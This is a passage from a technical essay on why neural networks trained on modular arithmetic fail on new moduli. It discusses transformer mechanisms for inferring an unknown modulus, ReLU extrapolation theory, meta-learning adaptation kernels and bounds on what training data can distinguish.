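The modulus is part of every angle in this solution. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives a formula for weights that let a network add perfectly modulo p without any training. Each weight is a cosine whose angle contains the factor 2π/p, so the weights must change when p does. Trained networks end up with similar weights.

If we use the network for modulus 113 to add 100 and 50 modulo 127, it gives 37, the remainder of 150 modulo 113, instead of the correct answer, 23. On the network's circles, 113 steps always lead back to the start, but modulus 127 needs 127 separate positions. At frequency 1, for example, the network places 100 at 319 degrees, but for modulus 127 it should be at 283 degrees.

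The network would still be right on about half of its possible inputs, because about half of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 have a sum below 113 and so don't wrap. It would be wrong on all the others. Although 113 and 127 are fairly close, the network has no setting that would turn one circle into the other, and training on a single modulus doesn't require one.

### Predicting a sequence with an unknown modulus

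Tao and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number x is followed by (ax + c) mod m, without fixing the modulus m. Programmers use this rule to generate numbers that look random.

Before they studied unknown moduli, Tao and colleagues worked out how a network predicts such sequences when m is always the same. It exploits a weakness of the rule. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 0 runs

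0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then repeats. The full sequence takes sixteen steps to repeat, but parts of it repeat much sooner. Even and odd numbers alternate. The remainders modulo 4 are 0, 3, 2, 1, over and over, and the remainders modulo 8 repeat every eight steps. So after the first eight numbers, we know that the ninth has the same remainder modulo 8 as the first, which leaves only 0 and 8. It is 8.

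This works because 8 divides 16. If d divides m, then taking the remainder modulo m doesn't affect the remainder modulo d. The remainders modulo d therefore follow the same rule with d in place of m:

z → (az + c) mod d

In binary, a number's remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8 are its last one, two and three bits. A transformer working modulo 2,048 (2¹¹) can therefore copy the lowest bits from an earlier number and compute only the higher ones.

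Tao and colleagues found that one layer with a single attention head was enough for this. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position and collects information from those positions in proportion to their weights. This head gave most weight to the number 2ᵏ places back, where 2ᵏ was the largest power of 2 that the sequence so far allowed. Accuracy rose in steps, each time the sequence became long enough to look back by the next power of 2. When they blocked all but the strongest connection, the network still predicted the copied bits correctly but not the higher ones.

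The useful distances are different for other moduli. The modulus 2,352 is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², so a network can split each number into its remainders modulo 16, 3 and 49, which together determine the number. This is the exact form of the decomposition that McCracken and colleagues describe. But if the network isn't given the modulus, it has to infer the factors from the sequence.

### How the network finds the modulus

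Tao and colleagues examined a four-layer transformer trained on 128 moduli up to 2,457, each with many values of a and c. They tested it on the moduli 1,800, 2,048 and 2,352. The test sequences had the longest possible period, so a sequence with modulus 2,048 ran through 2,048 numbers before repeating. The network receives far fewer numbers than that, so it can't succeed by copying from an earlier cycle.

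From their analysis, Tao and colleagues infer a procedure with three parts:

1. The network sorts numbers by their remainders modulo small numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, before it has settled on a modulus.
2. It estimates the modulus from the largest number in the sequence so far.
3. It uses the estimate to select the remainders that fit, copies the lower digits from earlier numbers and computes the higher ones.

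The sorting begins in the embedding. When Tao and colleagues plotted the embeddings along the main directions in which they varied, the numbers formed a semicircle, with even and odd numbers separated. They suggest that the circle stays open because the number at which it should close depends on the modulus. For example, 1,800 would have to coincide with 0 for modulus 1,800 but stay distinct from it for modulus 2,352.

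Attention heads in the first layer continue the sorting. One grouped numbers by their remainders modulo 14, another modulo 4 and another modulo 3, while two more dealt with remainders modulo 5. To test whether the network used these groups, Tao and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with a constant average, and looked at which digits of the predictions suffered:

| Test modulus | Factors | Head removed | Effect |
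|---|---|---|---|
| 2,352 | 2⁴ × 3 × 7² | Modulo 14 | Base-7 digits lost completely; base-2 and base-3 digits worse, but better than chance |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹ | Modulo 4 | All digits lost |
| 1,800 | 2³ × 3² × 5² | Modulo 3 | Base-3 digits much worse; base-2 and base-5 digits largely intact |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹ | Modulo 3 | Some bits slightly better early in the sequence; others barely worse |

The last case is a useful control because a head that sorts by remainders modulo 3 cannot help when the modulus is a power of 2. Removing it did little harm. If the first three results had come from general damage to the network, this removal should have had a similar effect.

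A different head in the first layer estimates the modulus by giving nearly all its weight to the largest numbers in the sequence. This is sensible because the numbers are spread fairly evenly from 0 to m − 1. Among 256 such numbers with modulus 2,048, the largest is about 8 below the modulus on average. In Tao and colleagues' example, the head's output most resembled the embedding of 2,033.

They confirmed the head's role with activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. They ran the network on a second sequence with the same a, c and starting number, but with modulus 1,024. Then they ran it on the sequence for modulus 2,048 and replaced this head's output with its output from the modulus-1,024 run. The network often predicted numbers below 1,024 as a result. Patching other heads could spoil the predictions, but it never had this effect.

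An estimate of 2,033 isn't good enough by itself, because its factors, 19 and 107, are useless for a sequence with modulus 2,048. Tao and colleagues suggest that the copied digits correct the error. The network was copying the lowest five bits, which makes sense if the modulus is a multiple of 32. The nearest multiple of 32 to 2,033 is 2,048, which is 15 away, but 2,016 is only 17 away. If the sequence already contains numbers larger than 2,016, that also rules out 2,016 as the modulus.

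Tao and colleagues call this correction hypothetical, and it is less well supported than the findings from removal and patching. Some indirect support comes from a head in a later layer, which collected information from distances that were multiples of 4 when the modulus was 2,048 and multiples of 14 when it was 2,352. This shows that the same weights can adapt to the modulus. How the network computes the higher digits remains unclear.

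### What the network needs

One layer was enough when the modulus was known, but when it was unknown, networks with fewer than three layers did badly at every width Tao and colleagues tried. The same threshold appeared for test moduli of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. A second attention head also helped a great deal. More heads may let a network sort by more primes, which would help with moduli whose factors are rare.

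The extra depth is consistent with the procedure, since a network has to estimate the modulus before it can choose which remainders to use. But Tao and colleagues leave open whether shallower networks can't represent the solution or can represent it but don't learn it in training.

The number of training moduli mattered much more than the number of values of a and c. As a rule of thumb, Tao and colleagues recommend that the number of training moduli be at least a quarter of the test modulus, or about 512 for modulus 2,048. This isn't a strict minimum, since the network they analyzed was trained on only 128.

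Success on new moduli also depended on which sequences the network trained on. Some values of a and c produce sequences that repeat within the stretch the network receives, and it learned to copy these first. It learned to predict sequences with longer periods later, and at the same point it began to succeed on moduli outside the training set. When Tao and colleagues trained only on sequences with short periods, the network never succeeded on new moduli, whereas training only on long periods led to success without the delay. Copying was enough to fit the short-period sequences, so training on them did little to make the network find the modulus.

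### How new were the test moduli?

The main experiments by Tao and colleagues test interpolation in modulus size, since the training range extended 20% past the largest test modulus. The encoding prevents tests above the training range, because each number has its own token, the unit of input to a transformer, and no tokens exist for numbers beyond that range. The network trained on moduli up to 2,457 could not receive or produce some of the numbers in a sequence with modulus 3,000.

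In a larger experiment, Tao and colleagues used a more flexible encoding that split each number into two base-256 digits. They trained a six-layer transformer with about 76 million weights on 32,768 moduli between 1,024 and 65,536. Given enough of the sequence, the network reached at least 60% accuracy on unseen moduli up to 65,536. A modulus sixteen times larger required only about two to two and a half times as many numbers from the sequence.

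Strictly, 65,536 is outside the training range, but only by one, and every number in the sequence still fits into two digits, so testing on it reveals little about extrapolation. The same design could test extrapolation properly by training on moduli up to, say, 40,000 and testing on 50,000 or 60,000. All the tokens would still be familiar from training, though some would never have appeared as a first digit.

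In a follow-up, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on moduli up to 2²², about 4.2 million, using generators that scramble the bits of each number before outputting it. But the networks were tested only on moduli they had trained on, so only the values of a and c were new. Neither study therefore shows what happens well above the largest training modulus.

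One advantage of the test moduli within the range was that training moduli were never far away. With 128 training moduli below 2,457, about one candidate in sixteen was in the training set, and the nearest training modulus to a test modulus would typically be about 8 away. In the larger experiment, about half of all candidates were in the training set.

The other advantage is that all the test moduli are products of small primes. The three in the detailed analysis have only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as prime factors, and the larger experiment tested powers of those four primes. About half of any random selection of training moduli are even, a third are multiples of 3 and a seventh are multiples of 7, so training includes many multiples of these primes. A harder test would be 1,922, which is 2 × 31². Only about four of 128 random training moduli would be multiples of 31, so the network might have no head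 that sorts numbers by their remainders modulo 31.

### Close in size or close in factors

Training on moduli of similar size helps a network estimate a new modulus, but not compute the digits. The neighbours of 2,048 are 2,047, which is 23 × 89, and 2,049, which is 3 × 683, and neither shares a factor with 2,048. A network that had learned only those two could estimate the size of 2,048, but the remainders it had learned would be the wrong ones for computing the digits. Training on 1,024, which divides 2,048, would help far more with the digits.

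Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, saw signs that a network learns related moduli together. They trained a four-layer transformer to compute aᵇ mod m, with a and b up to a million and m from 1 to 100. The best version reached about 80% accuracy, but it improved unevenly. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750 (an epoch is 300,000 examples), accuracy on moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, all the multiples of 23 in the range, rose from 20% to 100%. Similar jumps occurred for the multiples of 31, 39 and 47.

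The Chinese Remainder Theorem may explain this. A remainder modulo 46 follows from the remainders modulo 2 and 23, and a remainder modulo 92 follows from those modulo 4 and 23. The network had mastered moduli 2 and 4 within the first hundred epochs, so it may have needed only remainders modulo 23 to handle the whole family. If so, the jump for the multiples of 39, which is 3 × 13, should coincide with a jump for 13, 26 and 52.

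This explanation remains an inference. When Africa and colleagues looked for the families in the network's embeddings, they found no clear grouping of multiples after the jumps. They also trained on every modulus from 1 to 100, so although the experiment shows that related moduli can improve together, it didn't test whether a network that has learned 23, 46 and 69 could handle 92 without training on it.

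Related moduli can also speed up learning. Tao and Barkeshli found that a network with random starting weights reached only 4% accuracy on the 640th number after 75,000 steps on modulus 2²⁰. When they started instead from the weights of a network for 2¹⁸, and mixed in a few sequences with modulus 2¹⁸, accuracy reached 97%. Although the moduli differ by a factor of four, both are powers of 2, and the underlying sequences for 2²⁰ contain those for 2¹⁸ in their lowest 18 bits. Tao and Barkeshli also found that the embeddings grouped numbers by the same patterns of zeros at each size, so the larger network could reuse them.

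To help a network learn sums modulo q, *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) also trains it on sums modulo a multiple of q. The remainder modulo the multiple determines the remainder modulo q, so the two tasks have a period in common.

Which numbers count as close also depends on the operation. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113. The network again arranged the numbers on circles, but in order of powers of 3: 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, then 17, because 243 leaves 17 when divided by 113. Multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents, so on these circles multiplication becomes addition. The neighbours of 1 are 3 and 38, since 38 × 3 is 114, which leaves 1 when divided by 113. Nguyen found that 496 of the network's 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency when the numbers were in this order, compared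 with none in ordinary numerical order.

However, shared factors matter more in some tasks than in others. For addition with a single modulus, McCracken and colleagues found that networks learned similar numbers of frequencies whether the modulus was prime or had many factors. In the Odd-Even test, networks train only on odd moduli and are tested on even ones, so they never train on a modulus with the factor 2. Networks that do well on this test must rely mostly on how close the moduli are in size.

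## Why do a network's predictions go wrong far outside its training range?

The best-known explanation is that, for inputs larger than any in the training data, the function a network has learned usually continues as a straight line or levels off, whatever the true pattern does. In the 20-20 test, however, every input was familiar and only the modulus was new, so the adaptation step offers a more direct explanation. Meta-training on moduli 1 to 20 determines how one step can change the predictions. Networks can also fail because they come to rely on weights that training never adjusted.

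### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs 0 for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a bend. A network of ReLUs draws a chain of straight pieces. Three units are enough to compute x mod 5 for the whole numbers from 0 to 9:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 5 max(0, x − 4) + 5 max(0, x − 5)

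The output climbs from 0 to 4, drops to 0 at x = 5 and reaches 4 again at x = 9. It has no bends after x = 5, so it keeps climbing. It gives 5 for x = 10, where the right answer is 0, and 94 for x = 99, where the right answer is 4. Two more units would produce the next drop, but the training examples stop at 9, so gradient descent would not reduce the training error by placing them there.

Every ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its output must eventually become straight. This might happen only very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it happens quickly. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the squared loss. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide, that its random starting weights have a particular scale, and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. If v is any direction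 from the origin and tv is a point far along it, then as t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βh

Here β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The distance needed to bring the network's slope within ε of β grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller requires at most about ten times the distance.

Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks of various depths and widths. They fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99. The networks failed to continue quadratic, square-root and cosine functions, but they did continue linear functions if the training data extended from the origin in enough directions. A sawtooth keeps dropping back to 0, so a straight line can follow it for one tooth at most.

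Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, distinguished two conditions for successful extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the training data must show all of its bends. The function |x| meets both conditions if the data include points on either side of 0, and ReLU networks then extrapolate it with almost no error. If the data cover only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth, the network does not reproduce the other forty-seven, even though it could represent all fifty.

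Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, can fail in the same way. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) trained one to predict a repeating signal directly from the time. The network recovered the signal between −5π and 5π, even from noisy data, but failed to recover it when they widened the range to between −8π and 8π. Recurrent networks that predicted each value from the previous ones did fairly well, though they became less accurate the further out they predicted.

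### Earlier evidence from the identity function

Networks can fail outside their training range even when they only have to output the number they receive. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to do this with numbers from −5 to 5, then tested them on numbers from −20 to 20. They averaged the results over a hundred networks for each type of unit. The error rose steeply outside the training range for every nonlinear type they tried. It was largest for sharply curved units such as the sigmoid and tanh, which level off for large inputs, and smaller for units that had learned to behave almost linearly.

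This seems to contradict the finding that ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. The training data covered both directions from 0, as Xu and colleagues require in one dimension. But their proof also assumes infinite width and enough training data, while Trask and colleagues used three hidden layers of eight units each. The small width may explain the disagreement, though neither study tests this.

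Trask and colleagues found the same contrast in arithmetic. They trained an LSTM to add two quantities and scored its error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is the error of an untrained network. The LSTM scored 0.0 on new values within the training range and 96.1 on values outside it.

Marcus has argued since 1998, based on similar failures, that multilayer perceptrons don't learn a rule such as f(x) = x, even when they have enough units to represent it. In his view, they learn associations that hold within the training distribution, while a person given a few examples would infer a rule for all numbers. The later work narrows this claim by showing that a network can extend some rules indefinitely, but only if the rule suits the network's straight pieces and the training data cover every bend. Remainders don't meet the second condition because they drop at every multiple of the modulus,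 including those outside the training range.

### Levelling off and falling back on an average

Not all networks continue in a straight line outside their training range. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on x² between −3 and 3. The ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had reached at the edge of that range. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELUs, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in transformers. Its output grew roughly linearly in both directions and was about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

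Layer normalisation also prevents unlimited growth. It rescales the activities in a layer to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such operation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network within a fixed bound, however large the input. In their tests, small networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

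Predictions that level off can reduce the error without recovering the pattern. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in the training data. Layer normalisation raised the R² from 0.31 to 0.50. On a sine wave, however, a constant prediction misses every later peak and trough.

With images and text, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the best answer the network could give without looking at the input. With the squared loss, it is the average training answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this pattern on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar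 inputs produced weaker signals. The output then depended mainly on the biases, the values each layer adds regardless of its input, which had come to encode the average answer. Some inputs didn't fit the pattern, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

Rocha and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of result by the type of network. Predictions typically grow without limit when a network takes a few numbers as input, predicts an unrestricted number and has no normalisation. They typically drift to a constant when a network has thousands of inputs, normalisation, or outputs that must be probabilities.

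The 20-20 results don't fit a complete drift to the training average. The average remainder for moduli 1 to 20 is about 4.6 on the inputs 0 to 99. A network that always gave this answer would have a mean squared error of about 170 on moduli 21 to 40, while Bencomo and colleagues report errors between 52 and 113 for their meta-trained networks. The MLPs and CNNs had errors of 52 to 66, somewhat below the 78 that a network would get by giving the best constant answer for each modulus. So they had learned something about the pattern from the adaptation examples, although their predictions were still very poor.

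### A larger number need not lie farther out

How a number is encoded determines whether a larger number is farther from the network's training inputs. In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) scaled numbers to lie between 0 and 1, wrote them in binary and gave each bit to an ordinary MLP as a separate input. They trained it on numbers below 0.7 and tested it on the rest. When the full range held 24 cycles, the network successfully continued sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves. With 17 cycles, its predictions were worse and varied widely between training runs.

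This doesn't contradict the theorem about straight lines. In binary, every input is a corner of a cube, and a larger number is a new combination of zeros and ones rather than a point farther from the origin. The method works only if each bit has been both 0 and 1 in training. The first bit is 0 for every number below a half, so the training data must extend past the middle of the range. Powell and colleagues don't claim to know why the method works, and they tested only numbers that the encoding could represent.

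The 20-20 test has no larger inputs. Its numbers are also given as bits or images, so a larger input would not simply lie farther along a line.

### Does the modulus leave its range inside the network?

Straight-line extrapolation could still cause the 20-20 failure if the network represents the modulus, m, internally. The network never receives m as an input, but the adaptation step might change the weights by an amount that grows with m. The later layers might then convert this amount into the width of the teeth. Meta-training would train those layers to produce the right widths for moduli up to 20. At modulus 30, the internal quantity would be larger than any in training, and the widths might continue in a straight line or level off. This is an inference, because Bencomo and colleagues did not look for such a quantity.

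Researchers could check this by adapting a trained network to each modulus from 1 to 20, recording how its weights or hidden activations change, and fitting a simple formula that estimates the modulus from those changes. They could then apply the formula to the changes for moduli 21 to 40. If the estimates kept rising with the modulus while the predictions went wrong, the fault would lie in the later layers. If the estimates stayed near 20, it would mean that the adaptation step did not capture the larger modulus.

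Such a formula could pick up something the network doesn't use, and it would be extrapolating too. The experimenters would therefore also need to intervene, for example by replacing the internal quantity with its value for another modulus and checking whether the width of the teeth changes to match. Tao and colleagues did something similar when they patched one attention head and made a transformer predict numbers for a smaller modulus.

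The curves published so far are weak evidence that the adaptation step fails. The LSTM whose curves resembled those of training moduli produced them even though its 20 adaptation examples clearly contradicted them. This would be expected if the internal quantity stayed within its usual range. But layer normalisation in the LSTM could also explain the curves, by keeping the later layers from responding to a larger value.

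### One step combines shapes learned in advance

A short calculation shows what the adaptation step can do. Suppose a new task supplies n adaptation examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). If the step from θ to θ′ is small, the output at any input x changes by approximately

f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ) ≈ Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(θ′ⱼ − θⱼ)

Each term multiplies the change in one weight by the effect of that weight on the output. Substituting the earlier formula for the Meta-SGD step, with n in place of K for the number of examples, gives

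f(x; θ′) ≈ f(x; θ) + (2/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ)

where

K(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ αⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ)

The function K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly an error at xᵢ affects the prediction at x. If the predictions at two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, correcting one also changes the other. Each adaptation example xᵢ contributes the function K(x, xᵢ) multiplied by its residual, the difference between the right answer and the network's first prediction. The adapted prediction is the original one plus a weighted sum of these functions.

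The new modulus affects only the residuals. K depends on the starting weights and step sizes, which meta-training fixed before the network received any examples for that modulus. For example, the inputs 20 and 40 have the same remainder for modulus 20 and for five other training moduli, so it often helps if a correction at 20 also applies at 40. For modulus 30, their remainders are 20 and 10, but the network can't replace K with a more suitable function, so it has to combine the shapes it already has.

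This calculation holds only for small steps. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* notes that K generally changes with the weights, although it stays constant in some theories of very wide networks. For MAML, *Global Convergence of MAML and Theory-Inspired Neural Architecture Search for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) proves that an infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a method using a fixed similarity function of this kind. Bencomo and colleagues used much narrower networks and Meta-SGD, so the formula only approximates their results.

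### Why a hundred answers may not be enough

A network can still fit the examples even if it has only certain shapes to combine. The values of K for all pairs of adaptation inputs form a table, or matrix. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for ordinary gradient descent, if this matrix is positive definite (it doesn't reverse or remove any pattern of residuals), then for any set of errors on those inputs, some change to the weights can correct them. But a single gradient step makes one particular change, which is not necessarily the best one available.

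With all hundred inputs as adaptation examples, let r be the list of residuals. To first order, one step changes the predictions by (2/100)Kr. For this to correct every error exactly, we need

Kr = 50r

Meta-training on moduli 1 to 20 trains the network to satisfy this condition on twenty lists of residuals. But a list of a hundred numbers can vary in a hundred independent directions, and twenty lists cover at most twenty of them. The training examples contain only noise in the other directions, so meta-training slightly favors ignoring those directions. That could explain why the LSTM's predictions for a new modulus were badly wrong even after it had received all the answers.

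The sawtooth for a new modulus always has a component in those other directions. Suppose we try to build x mod 21 as a weighted sum of the remainder functions for moduli 1 to 20, allowing negative weights. The function x mod 21 climbs steadily until it drops at 21. Modulus 2 must get a weight of 0 because it would produce a drop at 2. Modulus 3 must then get a weight of 0 because of its drop at 3, and the same reasoning rules out every other modulus up to 20 in turn, which leaves nothing to produce the drop at 21.

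By the same argument, no weighted sum of odd-modulus functions gives an even one, yet the networks did well on the Odd-Even test, so the missing directions can't be the whole explanation. The shapes learned from odd moduli up to 39 may suit teeth of similar widths, while those learned from moduli up to 20 may not suit teeth of very different widths. The network also isn't exactly linear in its weights, which may help it fill small gaps between moduli.

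The steps are probably also longer in the 20-20 test. On the inputs 0 to 99, the average remainder is about 13.9 for moduli 21 to 40, three times the average for moduli 1 to 20. This likely makes the residuals larger, and with them the changes to the weights. Meta-training tuned the step sizes for smaller changes.

Researchers could test this explanation on the trained networks. For each new modulus, they could compute K, use it to predict the effect of one step, and compare the prediction with the actual change. If the two agreed but were both far from the correct sawtooth, the error would come from the learned shapes. If the predicted change was close to the correct sawtooth but the actual change wasn't, the step would have been too large.

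### Evidence from other unfamiliar tasks

A model can make large errors away from its examples when a new function doesn't fit the shapes available to it. *Meta-LSQ* (2026), a related method, represents each new function as a weighted sum of basis functions and solves directly for the weights. After meta-training only on sine waves, which fit this basis exactly, it was tested on tanh curves, which don't. Its median error was about 40 times lower than that of an MLP trained with MAML, but its mean error was far higher because a few fits were wildly wrong in places without adaptation examples. A stronger penalty on large weights removed most of these failures. On triangle waves, the MLP's mean error was still far lower.

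The similarity functions also help explain ordinary training, which takes many small steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends a 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos on networks trained by gradient descent. According to the theorem, a trained network's prediction for a new input equals its prediction before training plus a contribution from each training example. That contribution comes from the example's errors during training, weighted by how similar its gradient is to the new input's. This similarity can change during training, unlike in the one-step formula.

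Guo and colleagues then trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted the gradients for individual images. After training, the gradients for these five digits formed separate clusters, but those for the unseen digits, 5 to 9, did not, even though some unseen digits look like familiar ones, as a 7 looks like a 1.

The plots compress many dimensions into two, which can hide structure, as Balestriero and colleagues warned for similar methods. But Guo and colleagues also compared gradients directly. In a network trained on all ten digits, the similarities between the digits and the letters M, N, U, V and A were uniformly low, with no clear pattern for any letter. These tests used new inputs, whereas the 20-20 test requires new answers to familiar inputs. So although they support the general idea that training shapes the similarities around familiar classes, they don't show that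 moduli above 20 lack suitable shapes.

### Weights that training never adjusted

A network can also fail simply because training never adjusted one of its units. Guo and colleagues trained a network of six ReLUs on the function 2x + 1, with inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one version, a unit's bend started at 2, so the unit output 0 for every training input, its gradient was always 0, and its bend never moved. For inputs above 2, the unit switched on and added its uncorrected output to the prediction. The test error stayed higher than in a version where all six bends started inside the training range.

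Marcus's network for copying binary numbers fails on odd numbers for a similar reason. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so gradient descent never adjusts the weights from the last bit, which was always 0 in training. The last output unit is trained only to output 0. A person who can copy the first three digits would copy the fourth the same way, but an MLP has separate weights for each digit, so what it learns about three of them doesn't carry over to the fourth.

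Networks that use a separate token for each number have the same problem. If a token never occurs in the input, the network has no examples from which to learn its embedding. If it is never the right answer, each training step lowers its score. A token may also appear in one position during training but never in another. If Tao and colleagues' larger transformer trained only on moduli up to 40,000, it would learn not to output first digits above 156, but answers for modulus 60,000 can have first digits up to 234.

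Bencomo and colleagues' networks largely avoid these problems. In the eight-bit strings, the bit worth 128 is 0 for every number up to 99, but it is also 0 in the tests. The networks give each remainder as a single number, so they have no untrained output unit for 39. Failing to produce answers above 19 could explain only a small part of the LSTM's error, as we saw earlier.

However, the adaptation step could still activate hidden units that were inactive for every training modulus. One could test this by adapting a network to each modulus in turn and recording which units respond to the inputs from 0 to 99. If some units became active only for moduli above 20, and switching them off reduced the error, untrained weights would be causing part of the error.

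## Can more optimisation recover structure that the training tasks lack?

Bencomo and colleagues suspect that more optimisation can't recover structure that the training tasks lack, because they see meta-learning as a "blind" process that distils only the structure present in those tasks. Stronger generalisation may then need something beyond "pure optimization alone", such as an architecture with suitable constraints. They also mention training methods that explicitly reward stronger generalisation, so they don't dismiss every kind of optimisation.

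The word "blind" comes from *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020), which compares learning in brains and artificial networks with evolution. Natural selection produced wings and retinas without understanding the problems they solve. Hasson and colleagues argue that a large network likewise adjusts its weights until it fits its examples, without modelling the rule that generated them. They call this "direct fit" and expect it to work very well between the examples and badly beyond them.

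One of Hasson and colleagues' demonstrations closely resembles the remainder experiment. They gave an LSTM 100 values from one second of a sine wave and trained it to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but never exactly 3 or 4. The network had to infer the frequency from the values. It correctly continued waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. Hasson and colleagues accept this failure because they think a broad enough training set leaves few cases outside its range. Bencomo and colleagues treat the same kind of failure as a limit to overcome.

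The meaning of "structure present in the training tasks" is unclear, because more than one rule can fit the same tasks. In the 20-20 test, the rule x mod m describes all twenty training tasks, but so does a rule that computes x mod m for moduli up to 20 and treats every larger modulus as 20. Both rules have the same error on every training task, so training for longer cannot separate them unless something other than the error favours one of them.

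### What the training data leave open

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a version of this for single functions. Suppose the true function is one of two known candidates, and we have n noisy examples from a limited range of inputs. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the candidates over that range, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A test looks at the examples and picks a candidate. If p₁ is its chance of being right when the first candidate is true, and p₂ its chance when the second is true, then

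min(p₁, p₂) ≤ Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Each candidate predicts a list of n outputs, and the best test picks the list closer to the observed outputs. It fails only if noise moves the data more than halfway from the right list to the wrong one. The lists are typically about √n ε apart, and dividing half that distance by σ gives the formula.

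If the candidates agree everywhere in the range, ε is 0 and the bound is Φ(0), or one half. No test can then do better than a coin toss, however many examples it uses. For example, x mod 50 and x mod 60 agree on every input from 0 to 49. The bound applies to every procedure that uses only the examples, including gradient descent run for any number of steps.

When the gap is small but not zero, more examples do help, though perhaps very slowly. The main illustration used by Aguilar and colleagues is sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

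x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than about 0.007, and their root-mean-square gap is about 0.0015. With noise of 0.1, as in the remainder experiment, the formula limits the success rate in telling them apart to 59% with a thousand examples. The limit reaches 99% with about a hundred thousand. Outside the range, a single example at x = 2π would be enough, because the sine is 0 there and the polynomial is 11.9.

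Aguilar and colleagues then trained a network with five hidden layers on sin x between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. They trained an identical network with the pair (sin x, cos x) as input instead of x. Within the training range, both networks had an average error of 0.3% of the average size of the true values. Outside it, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was 0.3%. The first network did worse than always answering 0, which would give an error of 100%.

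This experiment had no noise, so the examples did distinguish the sine from the polynomial, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't apply to it. Beyond the training range, the first network continued as a smooth curve that gradually levelled off. It didn't match the polynomial either, with an error of 100.6% against it. The second network's task was easy because its first input was already the answer. So the experiment shows that networks with equal training error can behave very differently outside the range, but not that a network would learn the right features on its own.

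Two of their other experiments are more informative about that. In one, with several periodic inputs, they gave a network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error within the training range was 0.004, slightly lower than the 0.008 for a network with the right frequency. Outside that range, its error was 0.258, while the other network's was still 0.008. Choosing between them by training error would therefore have selected the network that extrapolated worse.

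In the other experiment, which involved remainders directly, each position t in a sequence had a label that depended only on t mod P, through a fixed table of random labels. Networks trained on four full periods and then had to label the next two. With the standard sinusoidal position codes used in many transformers, a transformer made no errors in the training range when P was 64, but got 98.4% of the later labels wrong, compared with 99.6% for guessing. With codes that repeated exactly every P positions, the error never averaged more than about 0.2%. Aguilar and colleagues also tried codes with adjustable frequencies, which could represent the right period, but gradient descent didn't reliably find it. A network can fit four periods by memorising the label at each position, so it can reach a low training error without finding the period.

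Data from just beyond the training range did help. In 300 trials with a sine wave, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four sets of features, including sines and cosines, polynomials and the raw input. Using cross-validation, which tests each option on examples held out from within the training range, they chose the sines and cosines 81% of the time. When they tested the options on examples just outside the range, they chose correctly every time.

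Something similar is possible with the twenty training moduli. Instead of selecting network sizes by their error on the moduli used for training, Bencomo and colleagues could train candidates on moduli 1 to 15 and select by the error on moduli 16 to 20. This would favour networks that extrapolate, and the selection would not require any modulus above 20. It would work only if at least one candidate extrapolates and if what works on moduli 16 to 20 also works above 20.

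### A prior that leaves out modulus 25

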